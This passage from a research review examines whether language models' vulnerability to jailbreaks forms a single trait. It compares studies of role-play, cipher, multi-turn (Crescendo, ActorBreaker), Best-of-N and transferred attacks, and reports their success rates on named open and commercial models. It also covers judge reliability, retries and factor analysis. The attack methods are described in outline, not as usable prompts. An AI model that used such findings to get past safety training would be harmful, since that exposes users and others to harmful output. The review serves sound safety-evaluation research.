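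The 90% figure shows that the new attack is strong enough to break even the most resistant of the four models. It isn't evidence of a hidden weakness that ordinary tests miss, because gpt-oss-120b was also the most robust model under the new attack, which reached a score of 4 on every request to the other three. It also had the lowest rates under human jailbreaks (8%) and under Crescendo, a multi-turn attack (56%). A single trait would predict this order.

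Part of that strength comes from the number of attempts, since the search could try up to 100 conversations per request. It had succeeded on 40% of requests to gpt-oss-120b after ten attempts and on 74% after fifty. gpt-oss-120b was also the judge, so its errors may differ between its own responses and those of other models. The researchers had no human judges to check it.

Their fifth method, a set of simple encodings, scored below 2.5% on all four models. Scores this close to zero can't be used to rank the models, so they can't show whether vulnerability to ciphers goes with vulnerability to role-play. Nor do they show that gpt-oss-120b resists obfuscation in general, since the attack that succeeded on 82% of requests in the other study is also an obfuscation attack.

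Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues then took 40 conversations that had received the maximum score on gpt-oss-120b and tried them unchanged on commercial models. The conversations succeeded on 70% of requests to each of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but on only 17.5% to Claude Opus 4.7 and 15% to Claude Sonnet 4.6. Because the conversations were reused, these results can't show whether the Claude models are more robust overall, or whether they are less like gpt-oss-120b and a search run directly on them would find other conversations that work.

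### How the choice of attacks affects the ranking

Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested 49 models, the largest set in these studies, with 19 attacks on 100 requests. Their PandaGuard software runs attacks, defences and judges in a common framework. To make the comparison fair, they used the same small model, Llama 3.1 8B, wherever an attack needed a model to write or improve its prompts.

Success rates were low, counting only responses that the judge scored 10 out of 10. The best attack, a random search for suffixes, averaged 24%, followed by a role-play prompt at 15% and a method that puts the request in the past tense at 13%. Commercial models were generally more resistant than open ones, but newer models were not consistently safer. Qwen3 models, for instance, could be more vulnerable than the older Qwen2.5. Some pairs of model and attack had unexpectedly high success rates, which the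 researchers took as a sign of "specialized vulnerability patterns".

The results for GPT-4o show how much such findings depend on the attacks. Attacks on it succeeded less than 3% of the time on average in this study, among the lowest rates reported, but 74.5% of the time in the study by Fang and colleagues, who name it as one of three models vulnerable to nearly everything. The two studies used different requests and counted success differently, but these differences seem unlikely to explain a gap of more than 70 percentage points.

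Part of the reason is probably how researchers develop attacks. Of the 30 attacks that Fang and colleagues rebuilt, 19 come from papers that had reported results on GPT-4o. An attack that failed on the main model its designers tried would have been less likely to be published. Collections of published attacks therefore tend to contain attacks that work on the models that were popular targets at the time, which makes those models look worse than equally vulnerable models that nobody targeted.

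HarmBench has a similar problem. Its transferred TAP prompts, which a second model had developed against GPT-4, succeeded on 82% of requests to GPT-4 Turbo. That rate is as high as on Mixtral 8x7B, whose developers took no specific safety measures. Ordinary TAP, which runs a separate search for each target and uses a weaker judge to guide it, succeeded on 42% of requests to GPT-4 Turbo and 85% of requests to Mixtral. Mixtral therefore looks twice as vulnerable as GPT-4 Turbo under ordinary TAP, but no more vulnerable under the transferred prompts.

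Two attacks with equal success rates may also exploit different vulnerabilities and require different defences, as Xu and colleagues point out in their benchmark of 13 attacks. Chu and colleagues tested attacks on nine models with eight defences and found that those built from hand-made rules often succeed but are easy to block. A high correlation between two attacks on undefended models therefore does not guarantee that one defence will stop both.

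### Disagreement between judges

Shen and colleagues also scored the same responses with four judges. One was a rule that counts a response as harmful unless it begins with a typical refusal phrase, such as an apology. The other three were language models given identical instructions. The rule gave much higher success rates than the language models for every kind of attack. Cohen's kappa between the rule and the language models was between 0.07 and 0.13, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The language models agreed moderately well with each other, although GPT-4o was stricter than the other two.

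If a model that cannot read a cipher replies with nonsense, the rule would count the reply as a successful jailbreak, but a language-model judge would not. With enough such models in the sample, whether the success rates of role-play and cipher attacks are positively or negatively correlated could depend on the scoring method.

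## How measurement error and chance in training distort the correlations

Errors in measured success rates can raise or lower a correlation. Random noise makes vulnerabilities to two attack families look less related than they are. An error that affects a model's rates under both families makes them look more related, as when a judge overrates the harm in that model's style of answer. The correlation also depends on which models researchers include and on chance in each model's training.

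### Correcting for noisy success rates

Suppose researchers run an attack twice on the same models, and the two sets of success rates correlate at 0.7. That figure is the reliability of the measurement. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman worked out how much unreliable measurements weaken a correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

If the true correlation between vulnerability to two attack families is 0.8, and the two measures have reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.7, the observed correlation will be 0.8 × √(0.6 × 0.7), or about 0.52. Dividing 0.52 by √(0.6 × 0.7) recovers the 0.8. Without this correction, a strong relationship would look moderate.

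Reliability depends on how much the models differ as well as on the number of requests. A success rate of 30% over 200 requests has a standard error of about 3.2 percentage points. If the models' true rates have a standard deviation of 20 points, the reliability is about 0.97. If the standard deviation is only 4 points, the reliability is 0.60, and with 50 requests it drops to 0.28. These figures treat each request as an independent draw, which somewhat overstates the noise when every model gets the same requests. The correction therefore changes the correlations little for a pool like HarmBench's, where rates range from near zero to over 80%, but it could change them a lot for a comparison of well-defended models.

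Researchers can estimate reliability without repeating the test by splitting the responses into two halves and comparing the scores. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, did this for small models that had each answered thousands of jailbreak prompts 20 times. They also gave twelve models the same safety training twice, from the same starting weights and with the training examples in the same order. The prompt-level correlation between the two versions of each model averaged 0.945 before correction for measurement error and 0.9999 after it, so the correction removed almost exactly the intended amount of noise.

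But the formula assumes that the errors in the two measurements are unrelated. Suppose two attacks have true success rates that are uncorrelated across models, each with a standard deviation of 10 points. Suppose also that the judge overstates or understates each model's success rate by the same amount for both attacks, and that this error has a standard deviation of 5 points across models. The measured rates will correlate at 25 / (100 + 25) = 0.2 instead of 0. Splitting the responses in half does not reveal the problem, because the judge makes the same error on both halves. Spearman's correction would make the false correlation slightly larger.

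### Too few models

A correlation over a handful of models is very uncertain even when each success rate is measured exactly. The usual way to get a confidence interval starts by applying the inverse hyperbolic tangent to the correlation. The result has a standard error of roughly 1/√(n − 3) for n models. A correlation of 0.5 becomes 0.549, and with 10 models the standard error is 0.378. The 95% interval therefore runs from −0.19 to 1.29, which converts back to correlations between −0.19 and 0.86. The data would be compatible with a strong common trait, no relationship, or a weak negative relationship.

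Correcting for unreliability doesn't help with this, because it scales up the interval along with the estimate. With reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.7, the interval would run from −0.29 to 1.33, although a correlation can't exceed 1.

With 28 models, as in the HarmBench calculation, an observed correlation of 0.85 has an interval of roughly 0.70 to 0.93, so the raw correlations are clearly positive. The partial correlations are much less certain. A value of 0.49 has an interval of about 0.14 to 0.73, so differences between pairs of attacks are weak evidence that the pairs are related differently. Estimating a correlation of 0.5 to within 0.1 would take about 220 models.

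These intervals also assume independent models. With several from the same developer, as in HarmBench, the real ones are wider.

### Floors, ceilings and barely trained models

An attack that fails on all 50 requests could still have a true success rate of up to about 6%, so two models that both score zero may differ in ways the test cannot detect. If most of the models score zero, the correlation depends almost entirely on the few that don't. The same problem occurs when an attack nearly always succeeds.

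When attack success rates are close to 0% or 100%, correlations usually weaken, because the remaining differences between models are mostly noise. But correlations can also strengthen if some models are near 0% under every attack and others are near 100%. The data then form two groups, and the overall correlation is high even if there is none within each group.

Adding models with hardly any safety training creates the same pattern. Suppose 16 safety-trained models have an average success rate of 20% under each of two attacks, with a standard deviation of 10 points and no correlation between the two rates. We then add four barely trained models that average 80% under both attacks, with the same standard deviation and again no correlation. The variance within each group is 100, and the difference between the groups adds 0.2 × 0.8 × 60² = 576 to both the variance and the covariance. The correlation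 across all 20 models rises from zero to 576/676 = 0.85.

Even one barely trained model among 20 would raise the correlation to about 0.63. Rank correlations are less sensitive to extreme models, because one can rank only one place above the next. But in the example with four barely trained models, the rank correlation would still be about 0.48.

Such models are a useful comparison if the question is whether safety training reduces vulnerability to several attack families at once. But when they are included, a high correlation mainly shows that models with safety training resist attacks better than models without it, which hardly anyone disputes. For predicting which of two commercial models will resist an untested attack, the relevant correlation is the one among the 16, which is zero in the example.

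### Judges

If a judge is equally lenient towards every model, it adds the same amount to every attack success rate and leaves correlations across models unchanged. Many alarming results about judges are therefore less relevant here than they seem.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three open models with 50 requests and scored the results in three ways. One method counted any response without a typical refusal phrase as a success, another used a trained classifier, and the third had a language model follow a rubric that checks whether an answer is specific and convincing. Translation into rare languages had the highest success rate of the eight attacks under the phrase check (96%) and the lowest under the rubric (2.7%). The researchers read 50 of the responses from Vicuna and found that 31 simply translated the request back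 into English.

Averaged over the eight attacks, the three methods put the models in the same order: Vicuna was the most vulnerable and Llama 2 the least. But this was not true for each attack. The results for PAIR, in which a second model rewrites the request, are the clearest exception:

| Scoring method | Llama 2 7B | Vicuna 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refusal phrase | 88% | 96% | 90% |
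| Trained classifier | 60% | 44% | 34% |
| Rubric | 8% | 34% | 20% |

Llama 2 is the most vulnerable model when scored with the classifier and the least vulnerable when scored with the rubric, so a correlation between PAIR and any other attack could change sign with the scoring method. Nguyen and colleagues had no independent human labels, which makes it hard to tell which method is right. The scores also differ for reasons other than how each method judges a response. A separate model chose which response the classifier scored, and the model that applied the rubric had also guided the PAIR attack.

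The wording of a judge's instructions can also change a model's measured rate of harmful responses. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote twelve versions of the instructions with the same definition of harm and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 apply each one to the same responses. The responses came from six models given HarmBench requests with no attack. DeepSeek V3's measured rate ranged from 13% to 38% across the twelve versions, while GPT-4.1's stayed between 3% and 5%.

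A shift that affects some models much more than others could distort a correlation, but this one changed the ranking of the six models only a little. Pairs of rankings had an average Kendall's tau of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement. DeepSeek V3 was always the least safe, and most of the swaps were between models in the middle. Much of the effect also seems to come from copyright requests, which make up a quarter of the set. The wording moved the rate by 40 points for those requests and by less than 6 points in every other category. Leaving out copyright, as the HarmBench correlations in this account do, probably removes most of the problem.

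Some judges are clearly better than others. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges with human labels on two sets of responses. The best, JADES, breaks the request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. Its verdicts matched the human labels on 92% of responses in the first set and 95% in the second. The researchers who created JADES also created the first set, which may have favoured it, but not the second.

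The second set contained 330 responses without refusals, 73 of which people had labelled as successful jailbreaks. The judge from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, matched the human labels on 85.5% of these responses, and 64.7% of its success labels were correct. These figures imply that it labelled about 85 responses as successful, 30 of them wrongly, and missed 18 real successes. Its overall success rate was close to the true rate because the errors partly cancelled. Whether such errors raise or lower a correlation depends on which models they affect, which overall accuracy doesn't show.

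### Attack settings

Most attacks have settings that the researcher must choose, such as the number of examples in the prompt. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* proposes measuring how much this choice matters by subtracting the average success rate over all tested settings from the best setting's rate, then dividing the difference by the best rate. The result is zero when all settings work equally well and close to 1 when the best setting works far better than the average.

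For PAIR, the study tried three sets of instructions for the attacking model and up to three rounds of rewriting. On Mistral 7B, the best combination succeeded on 69% of requests and the average was 40%, which gives a value of 0.43. Qwen3 0.6B was more vulnerable than Mistral under all nine combinations, so the choice of combination would not have changed their order.

The study also tested bijection learning, an obfuscation attack in which examples in the prompt teach the model a cipher. Across 36 settings, the best success rate on Mistral was 81% and the average was 16%, a value of 0.80. But the best setting left all 26 letters unchanged, so it did not disguise the request. Among the settings that replaced letters, the highest success rate was 28%. The 81% therefore measures how Mistral responds to examples followed by a readable request, rather than its vulnerability to obfuscation.

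The sensitivity measure can't detect this kind of problem. It also depends on which settings the researchers include, because adding useless ones raises it. In a study of attack families, changing a setting in a way that alters the kind of attack is worse than changing only the attack's strength. It could make vulnerability to obfuscation correlate with vulnerability to many-shot attacks when the two have little in common.

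### Unequal numbers of attempts

More attempts raise the success rate but do not necessarily change how models rank. If, for a given model, every request has the same chance p of success per attempt, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K, so the model with the higher p has the higher success rate for any K.

Real models comply with some requests more readily than others, so changing the number of attempts per request can reverse the order in which models rank. Suppose one model always complies with 20% of requests and never with the rest, while another has a 5% chance of complying with any request on each attempt. With one attempt per request, their success rates are 20% and 5%. With ten attempts, they are 20% and 40%. If a study gave role-play one attempt and multi-turn escalation ten, these models would rank in opposite orders on the two families, even if a single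 attempt from either family worked equally well.

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence on how success grows with attempts. The attack makes small random changes to a request's text, such as its capitalization, and retries until a version works. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a single unaltered request succeeded less than 1% of the time. The attack succeeded on 41% of requests within 100 attempts and on 78% within 10,000. The researchers checked the apparent successes by hand.

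Across models, success followed an approximate power law in the number of attempts N:

−log(ASR) = a × N^(−b)

Many of the models had a similar b, which sets how quickly success grows, while the value of a varied considerably. Models with the same b keep their order as N grows, so reversals like the one in the invented example may be uncommon for this attack if every model gets the same number of attempts.

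To see how much of their attack's success came from repetition alone, Hughes and colleagues compared the attack with sending the unchanged request 500 times. Randomly changing the request made the success rate 3.5 to 22 times as high on three leading models. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, the attack's success rate reached 24%, which implies about 7% for plain repetition.

Repetition made an even larger difference for Llama 2 in the experiments by Nguyen and colleagues. No plain request succeeded on the first attempt, but after 100 attempts half had produced a response that the rubric judge counted as harmful. One researcher who read the responses informally estimated the figure at about 42%. None of the eight attacks had a success rate above 30% under the same rubric, though they had far fewer attempts.

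The researchers also changed the number of attempts for two attacks on Vicuna. Originally, an attack that repeatedly rephrases the request succeeded 64% of the time and a fictional scenario 32%. When each was allowed up to five responses, rephrasing succeeded 16% of the time and the scenario 66%. This change also cut the rephrasing attack's separate searches from five to one, so the number of responses may not be the only cause.

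### Do retries explain the success of multi-turn attacks?

Multi-turn attacks often have very high reported success rates, but they also tend to allow many retries or restarts. If retries account for most of their success, a low correlation between multi-turn and single-turn success rates might be due more to the number of attempts than to a separate weakness to long conversations.

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, a different group from the one-author study of judge instructions, tested five multi-turn attacks on four models with 159 HarmBench requests. Under the original settings, each attack could exchange up to 50 messages with the model. A limited version allowed ten exchanges and three retries per turn, with no restarts. The researchers also rescored the results, counting a success only if three judges agreed. The results for GPT-4o show how much both changes matter:

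| Multi-turn attack | Original settings and judge | Limited attempts | Limited attempts, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 74% | 79% | 67% |
| Chain of Attack | 93% | 81% | 45% |
| ActorBreaker | 65% | 31% | 20% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 87% | 79% | 18% |
| X-Teaming | 88% | 72% | 60% |

ActorBreaker, which switches to a new line of conversation when one fails, lost 20 to 36 points on each of the four models when attempts were limited. X-Teaming, which plans several conversations in advance, lost 16 to 31. Crescendo, which steers one conversation gradually towards the harmful request, changed by no more than 5 points on any model. Retries therefore explain much of the success of some multi-turn attacks, but almost none of Crescendo's. For Foot-in-the-Door, which tries to get the model to comply in small steps, the lenient judge mattered much more than retries.

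This doesn't show how much of multi-turn attacks' advantage over single-turn attacks comes from retries. Zhang and colleagues compared multi-turn attacks with each other, and even their limited version allowed several tries. A fair test would give a single-turn attack the same number of attempts and the same judge. Still, Crescendo's results make it unlikely that retries explain the whole advantage.

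The ranking of the attacks changed far more than the ranking of the models. Crescendo rose from fourth to first on GPT-4o, but all five attacks succeeded least often against GPT-5 both before and after the changes. Model-level correlations use only the differences between models, so they may be more robust than attack rankings. However, four models are too few to be confident of this, and the other three models changed order for some attacks.

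### Training the same model again

Training is another source of chance, and better judges and equal numbers of attempts would not remove it. Training starts from random weights and processes the data in a random order. A number called the seed determines both. Chang and colleagues tested whether a model retrained on the same data would be vulnerable to the same jailbreaks.

The researchers started from a public collection of models with 1 billion parameters, covering 25 mixtures of pretraining data. Each mixture has three models pretrained with different seeds. The researchers gave two copies of each of these 75 models the same safety training, but with the examples in a different order for each copy, which made 150 models. They then collected 20 responses from every model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts and used the WildGuard classifier to measure how often each model failed to refuse.

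The table compares pairs of models by how much of their training they share. The correlations are at the prompt level and are corrected for the noise from having only 20 responses. The third column gives the chance that a prompt which breaks one model at least nine times in ten also breaks the other that often. The last column covers pairs of attack templates (fixed texts that can carry any request) where one template leads by 10 to 20 points on the first model. It gives the share of these pairs in which the other template leads on the second model.

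| What the two models share | Prompt-level correlation | Strong prompts that carry over | Template leads reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run and data | 0.984 | 75% | 2% |
| Data only | 0.811 | 61% | 25% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 59% | 27% |

A new pretraining run lowered the correlation by 0.173, and also changing the data lowered it by only another 0.032. The three figures were in the same order for all 25 mixtures. The drop was slightly larger in models with 150 million and 300 million parameters, and about the same when the researchers replaced the safety data with another public set.

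The most effective attack template also often depended on chance. When a model was pretrained again, the best of 91 templates stayed the same in 27% of pairs, compared with 67% for pairs of models from the same pretraining run. Each template had only 5 to 24 prompts, so some changes in the best template are noise.

A correlation of 0.811 is still high, and the paper's title makes the differences sound larger than they are. The tenth of prompts that worked best on one model worked only about 7% less often on a model from another run with the same data. Most prompts that break one of these models also break the others. The models differ in detail, but distinctively enough that the researchers could use a model's responses to 50 random prompts to identify which of 75 pretraining runs it came from, with 98% accuracy.

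The choice of seed explains little of this variation. The researchers pretrained one model twice more with its original seed, keeping the starting weights and data order the same. The three models correlated with one another at 0.844 on average, barely more than models with different seeds. Tiny differences in how graphics processors carry out the calculations were enough to change the result of training, so recording the seed doesn't make a model's weaknesses reproducible.

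### Checking the judge by hand

If WildGuard made the same mistakes on near-identical responses, it would exaggerate how similar two models from one pretraining run are. To check this, two of the researchers labelled 1,200 responses from four models without knowing which model had produced each response or how WildGuard had labelled it. Under their labels, models from the same pretraining run still correlated more strongly than models from different runs, by 0.156 (95% interval 0.036 to 0.294). The difference was 0.203 under WildGuard's labels for the same responses.

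So the effect is probably real, though the human check can't rule out that WildGuard exaggerates it considerably. These figures are not corrected for noise, so they aren't directly comparable with the 0.173 above. The labelling was also difficult, and the two researchers disagreed on 332 responses before discussing them. In nearly half of these, one called the response a refusal and the other called it harmless compliance.

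WildGuard was much worse at measuring how often jailbreaks succeed. It missed many refusals and put the average success rate at 53%, but a separate check of 400 responses reduced the estimate to 28%. Adjusting for WildGuard's errors changed the 0.173 to 0.168. A judge can therefore be wrong about the success rate by about a factor of two and still give nearly the right correlations, as long as it makes similar mistakes on every model.

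### What a vulnerability profile belongs to

These results are evidence against treating a model's vulnerability profile as a property of its training recipe. If a model is weak against one role-play template and strong against another, some of that pattern comes from the particular pretraining run, and a second run of the same recipe might not share it. Testers can't measure how much of the pattern comes from the run by testing only one model.

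Average vulnerability depends more on the data mixture, which accounted for 49% of the variance in the 150 models' average rates. The pretraining run accounted for 32% and the order of examples in safety training for 19%. When the researchers compared two data mixtures using one model from each, they misidentified the more vulnerable mixture 23% of the time, judged against the average of all six models per mixture.

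This chance variation can be treated as a real difference between models when the question is whether a particular model that resists role-play will also resist ciphers. But it is noise when the question is whether a training recipe protects against both families, and testing one model repeatedly doesn't reduce it. If each family's average rate has a reliability of 0.49 as a measure of the recipe, Spearman's formula predicts that a true correlation of 0.8 between the two families will be observed as 0.39, assuming that the chance effects on the two families are unrelated. They may well be related, since a weak run could be weak against everything, and the observed correlation would then be higher.

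The figure of 0.49 would not apply to a comparison of commercial models. All 150 models in the study had the same safety training and differed only in data, whereas companies use very different safety training methods, and those differences probably account for a larger share of the variance. The study also used only small models from one collection. Larger models might vary either less or more between runs, but testing this takes a lot of computation. One pretraining run at 1 billion parameters took about 745 hours of high-end GPU time.

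Chang and colleagues did not calculate correlations between attack families, so their study is not direct evidence for or against a single trait. A trait could determine how often a model is jailbroken even if which prompts succeed is due to chance.

### Why some requests are hard for every model

The result seems to conflict with one from *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, by Hughes and colleagues. According to Chang and colleagues' summary, the ranking of prompts by how hard they are to jailbreak was similar across models, though less so for one model with an added defence. If difficulty is similar across different companies' models, it is surprising that retraining one model changes which prompts break it.

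Both studies found a lot of agreement. Even the models that shared neither data nor a pretraining run correlated at 0.779. But the two studies measured different things. Hughes and colleagues used one attack, so their prompts differed mainly in the harmful request. The other study combined many requests with many templates, so a model could be weak against a particular combination.

Chang and colleagues separated these effects for 1,212 prompts that paired 300 requests with the 91 templates. For each model, they estimated how hard each request was and how strong each template was, then subtracted both estimates from the results. Before the subtraction, the correlation was 0.210 higher for models from the same pretraining run than for models that shared only their data. Afterward, it was 0.525 higher. So models that share only their data agree fairly well on which requests are hard and which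 templates are strong, but much less on which template works for which request.

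## Factor and item response models of safety tests

Correlations between attacks become hard to interpret once a study has more than a few attacks, because even eleven attacks make 55 pairs. Psychologists had the same problem with batteries of mental tests and developed methods for estimating how many underlying traits a set of scores reflects. Several research teams have recently applied these methods to language models.

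Their conclusions differ but may not conflict, because the teams varied different things, such as the topic of the harmful request, the language or the whole benchmark. The single-trait hypothesis is about what happens when the attack varies. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) conclude that safety is "primarily unidimensional". (This is a different group from the one behind *MT-JailBench*.) In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) reject a single dimension, and in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) settle on three dimensions.

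### Counting factors

Factor analysis uses the correlations among several scores to estimate a small number of unobserved variables that could have produced them. Principal component analysis, a simpler related method, finds the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variance, then the combination that captures the most of the remaining variance, and so on. Each combination is a component, and its eigenvalue is the amount of variance it captures. If every score has a variance of 1, the eigenvalues add up to the number of scores.

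If four attack families all correlate with each other at 0.6, the eigenvalues are 2.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, and the first component captures 70% of the variance. If the families instead form two pairs, with correlations of 0.8 within each pair and 0.2 between pairs, the eigenvalues are 2.2, 1.4, 0.2 and 0.2. The first component still captures 55% of the variance, even though there are two groups. A large first component is therefore weak evidence for a single trait unless the second is much smaller.

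### Item response models

Factor analysis usually works on averages, such as a model's success rate under each attack. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, works on the individual answers. In its two-parameter form, the probability that a model responds safely to a request is:

P(safe) = logistic(a(θ − b)), where logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the model's ability to respond safely, b is the difficulty of the request, and a is the request's discrimination, or how sharply it separates safer models from less safe ones. An attack can change both a and b. The figures below are invented and show one request sent to two models, A with θ = 1 and B with θ = 0.

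| Form of the request | a | b | A responds safely | B responds safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 2 | −1 | 98% | 88% |
| Moderate attack | 2 | 0.5 | 73% | 27% |
| Very strong attack | 2 | 3 | 2% | 0.2% |
| Attack with low discrimination | 0.5 | 0.5 | 56% | 44% |

The gap between the models ranges from 2 to 46 points, although a single trait produced every figure. But a single trait can't change the models' order, because the model with the higher θ is safer under every attack as long as a is positive.

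The two-parameter model is a precise version of the single-trait hypothesis, but fitting it doesn't test the hypothesis, because the calculation gives every language model a value of θ even if susceptibility consists of several traits. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026), for example, sets the number of dimensions to one in advance and estimates one "latent safety ability" per language model for each benchmark. Using a plain average doesn't avoid the problem. *Measurement Induced Confounding* (2026) points out that a sum of scores is itself a measurement model with strong assumptions, most obviously that every item counts equally. To test for a single trait, researchers have to compare item response models that have one θ with ones that have several, preferably on responses not used for fitting.

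### Harm topics

Zhang and colleagues used MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful requests in ten languages, covering 18 kinds of harm from theft to self-harm. They tested 16 commercial models from five companies, most at several settings for output randomness, for a total of 61 configurations. Each configuration answered every request ten times. Repetition matters a lot for this kind of analysis. When the researchers simulated data from a single trait, the first component captured only 24% of the variance with one response per request, but 73% with ten.

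In the real data, the first eigenvalue was 7.37 times the second, above the minimum ratio of 3 that the researchers had set. They conclude that models refuse different harms mainly through a shared mechanism.

The ratio is less impressive than it sounds, because it shows how much larger the first component is than the second, but not how much variance the first explains. If eighteen scores all correlated at 0.26, the ratio would be 7.3, but the first component would explain only 30% of the variance.

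The sample may also have raised the ratio. Sixteen of the 61 configurations were Grok models from xAI, which failed 5% to 28% of the time, while no other company's configuration failed more than 12% of the time. Such a vulnerable group can create a strong common factor by itself, as barely trained models can. On a second set of requests, XSafety, the ratio was 3.31, which Zhang and colleagues call borderline. They collected only one response per request on XSafety, so noise may explain part of the drop.

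Stewart and colleagues studied models' responses to HarmBench from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard run at Stanford. They left out three other sets of harmful requests on the leaderboard because almost every model passed almost every item. Their data cover 81 models and 398 requests, some direct, some with a longer scenario and some for copyrighted text.

They fitted each candidate model to 80% of the responses and used it to predict the rest. Log-loss measures the error in these predictions, so lower is better. The last column converts log-loss into the typical (geometric mean) probability that the model assigned to the actual responses.

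| Fitted model | Log-loss | Probability of actual outcome |
|---|---|---|
| One dimension, two parameters | 0.470 | 63% |
| One dimension, equal discrimination | 0.330 | 72% |
| One dimension, three parameters | 0.322 | 72% |
| Three dimensions, one per request type | 0.258 | 77% |
| Seven dimensions, one per harm domain | 0.255 | 77% |
| Without copyright: one dimension | 0.293 | 75% |
| Without copyright: two dimensions | 0.278 | 76% |

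The two-parameter model in the first row is a poor benchmark. It did much worse than a simpler version that gives every item the same discrimination, so something probably went wrong in the fitting. The best one-dimensional model adds a third parameter, a minimum chance of passing each item, but a three-dimensional model still beat it in every split of the data.

But most of that advantage seems to come from copyright. As Stewart and colleagues note, whether a model reproduces a protected text depends largely on whether it has memorized it, and that has little to do with refusing. With the copyright requests removed, splitting direct requests from those with a scenario improved the predictions in all five tests, but only by about one percentage point. The last two rows cover fewer requests, so they are comparable only with each other. These data do show a second dimension, but a single score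 would predict almost as well.

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. MultiJail has no copyright category, and in HarmBench the estimated abilities for the harm domains other than copyright mostly correlate at between 0.65 and 0.85. Six topics that all correlated at 0.75 would have a first eigenvalue 19 times the second, which would easily pass Zhang and colleagues' test of whether the first dimension dominates. Each topic would still have some variation of its own, which is what Stewart and colleagues were looking for when they asked whether one dimension is enough.

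Matching models on a single score that combines different kinds of request can also create misleading differences between developers. When Stewart and colleagues matched OpenAI and Anthropic models on their overall HarmBench ability, 13 requests still had different pass rates for the two companies. When they matched models separately on each type of request, only one did. This doesn't prove that the companies' models are alike, partly because there were only 21 models from OpenAI and 11 from Anthropic.

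### Predicting one topic from another

In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) treated harm topics as a prediction problem. They sent 79 models the last message from each of 2,622 multi-turn attacks, without the earlier turns. The messages fell into 12 categories, one of them harmless.

For each category, the researchers converted the models' responses to 70 messages into vectors and made a map that placed models with similar responses close together. They then predicted a model's success rate in another category from the rates of its five nearest neighbours. These predictions had smaller errors than guessing the average of all the models, regardless of which category was used to make the map. For most categories, the errors were also smaller than those from guessing the average of the other models from the same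 provider.

Maps based on harmless messages predicted about as well as those based on a typical harmful category. Helm and colleagues take this as a sign of a general "behavioral posture" rather than separate vulnerabilities to each category. That may be right, but models that respond similarly to harmless messages may also share training data or methods. If so, the prediction would work whether or not susceptibility is one trait.

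A one-parameter item response model gave every request the same discrimination and every language model a single ability. Given ten or more responses from a new language model, it predicted the overall success rate better than the map did. With five responses, its average error was 12.5 percentage points, compared with 10.8 for a combination of the ability estimate, the map and the raw success rate. These figures come from a judge that looked for refusal phrases. A single ability estimate therefore predicts the overall success rate across harm topics fairly well, although the map adds some information.

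The researchers also tested one small open model, Gemma 3 4B, with 100 different system prompts (the standing instructions a developer places before a conversation). Its success rate ranged from 22% to 80%. Whatever θ measures, it depends on the system prompt as well as the model's weights.

### Whole benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items in total. They first fitted a two-parameter item response model to each benchmark separately, which gave each language model eight ability scores. They then ran a factor analysis on these scores for the 134 models with complete enough results.

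| Number of factors | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| One | 47% |
| Two | 69% |
| Three | 77% |

A one-factor model reproduced the observed correlations very badly. Its RMSEA, a standard measure of error, was 0.32, and researchers usually want less than 0.06. A three-factor model did well on another index, but its RMSEA never fell below 0.06 either. Some checks indicated two factors rather than three, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe only "at least two" as the robust conclusion.

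This result does not clearly rule out a single trait, because not all of the benchmarks measure jailbreak resistance. One of them, TruthfulQA, tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. It belongs to a truthfulness factor that is almost unrelated to refusal, so there is no reason to expect jailbreak resistance to explain its scores.

Another benchmark, OR-Bench-Hard, rewards models for answering harmless requests that look harmful. It shares a factor with HarmBench and a similar benchmark, SORRY-Bench, but with the opposite sign, and its correlations with them are between −0.67 and −0.77. Models that refuse harmful requests more often also tend to refuse harmless ones more often. So any common trait behind these scores may be a general readiness to refuse rather than an ability to recognize harm, since a model that refused everything would also resist every attack family.

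The third factor, which the researchers call contextual harm, is based on AdvBench and a health benchmark, Health-ORSC, and correlates at 0.65 with refusal strictness. These two benchmarks are also the only ones of the eight that were scored by matching strings of text. The rest were scored with trained classifiers, language models or a similarity measure. AdvBench consists mostly of blunt requests with no context, so the scoring method seems at least as good an explanation for the factor as the type of harm.

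The benchmark most like an attack is the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark, which its creators describe as a test of "stylistic robustness". Its scores group with those from HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. This is limited evidence, from a single benchmark, that models which refuse plain requests also tend to refuse the same requests in another style.

### From harm topics to attack families

Even perfect agreement across harm topics would not show whether susceptibility is one trait across attack families. The invented figures below are attack success rates for four models on two topics, using two attack families.

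| Model | Role-play, fraud | Role-play, weapons | Cipher, fraud | Cipher, weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| B | 10% | 20% | 50% | 60% |
| C | 50% | 60% | 10% | 20% |
| D | 50% | 60% | 50% | 60% |

Within each attack family, the two topics correlate perfectly. A researcher who used only role-play or only ciphers would therefore find one dimension that explained all the variance. But vulnerability to role-play is unrelated to vulnerability to ciphers, so the eigenvalues for all four columns are 2, 2, 0 and 0, which means there are two equally important dimensions.

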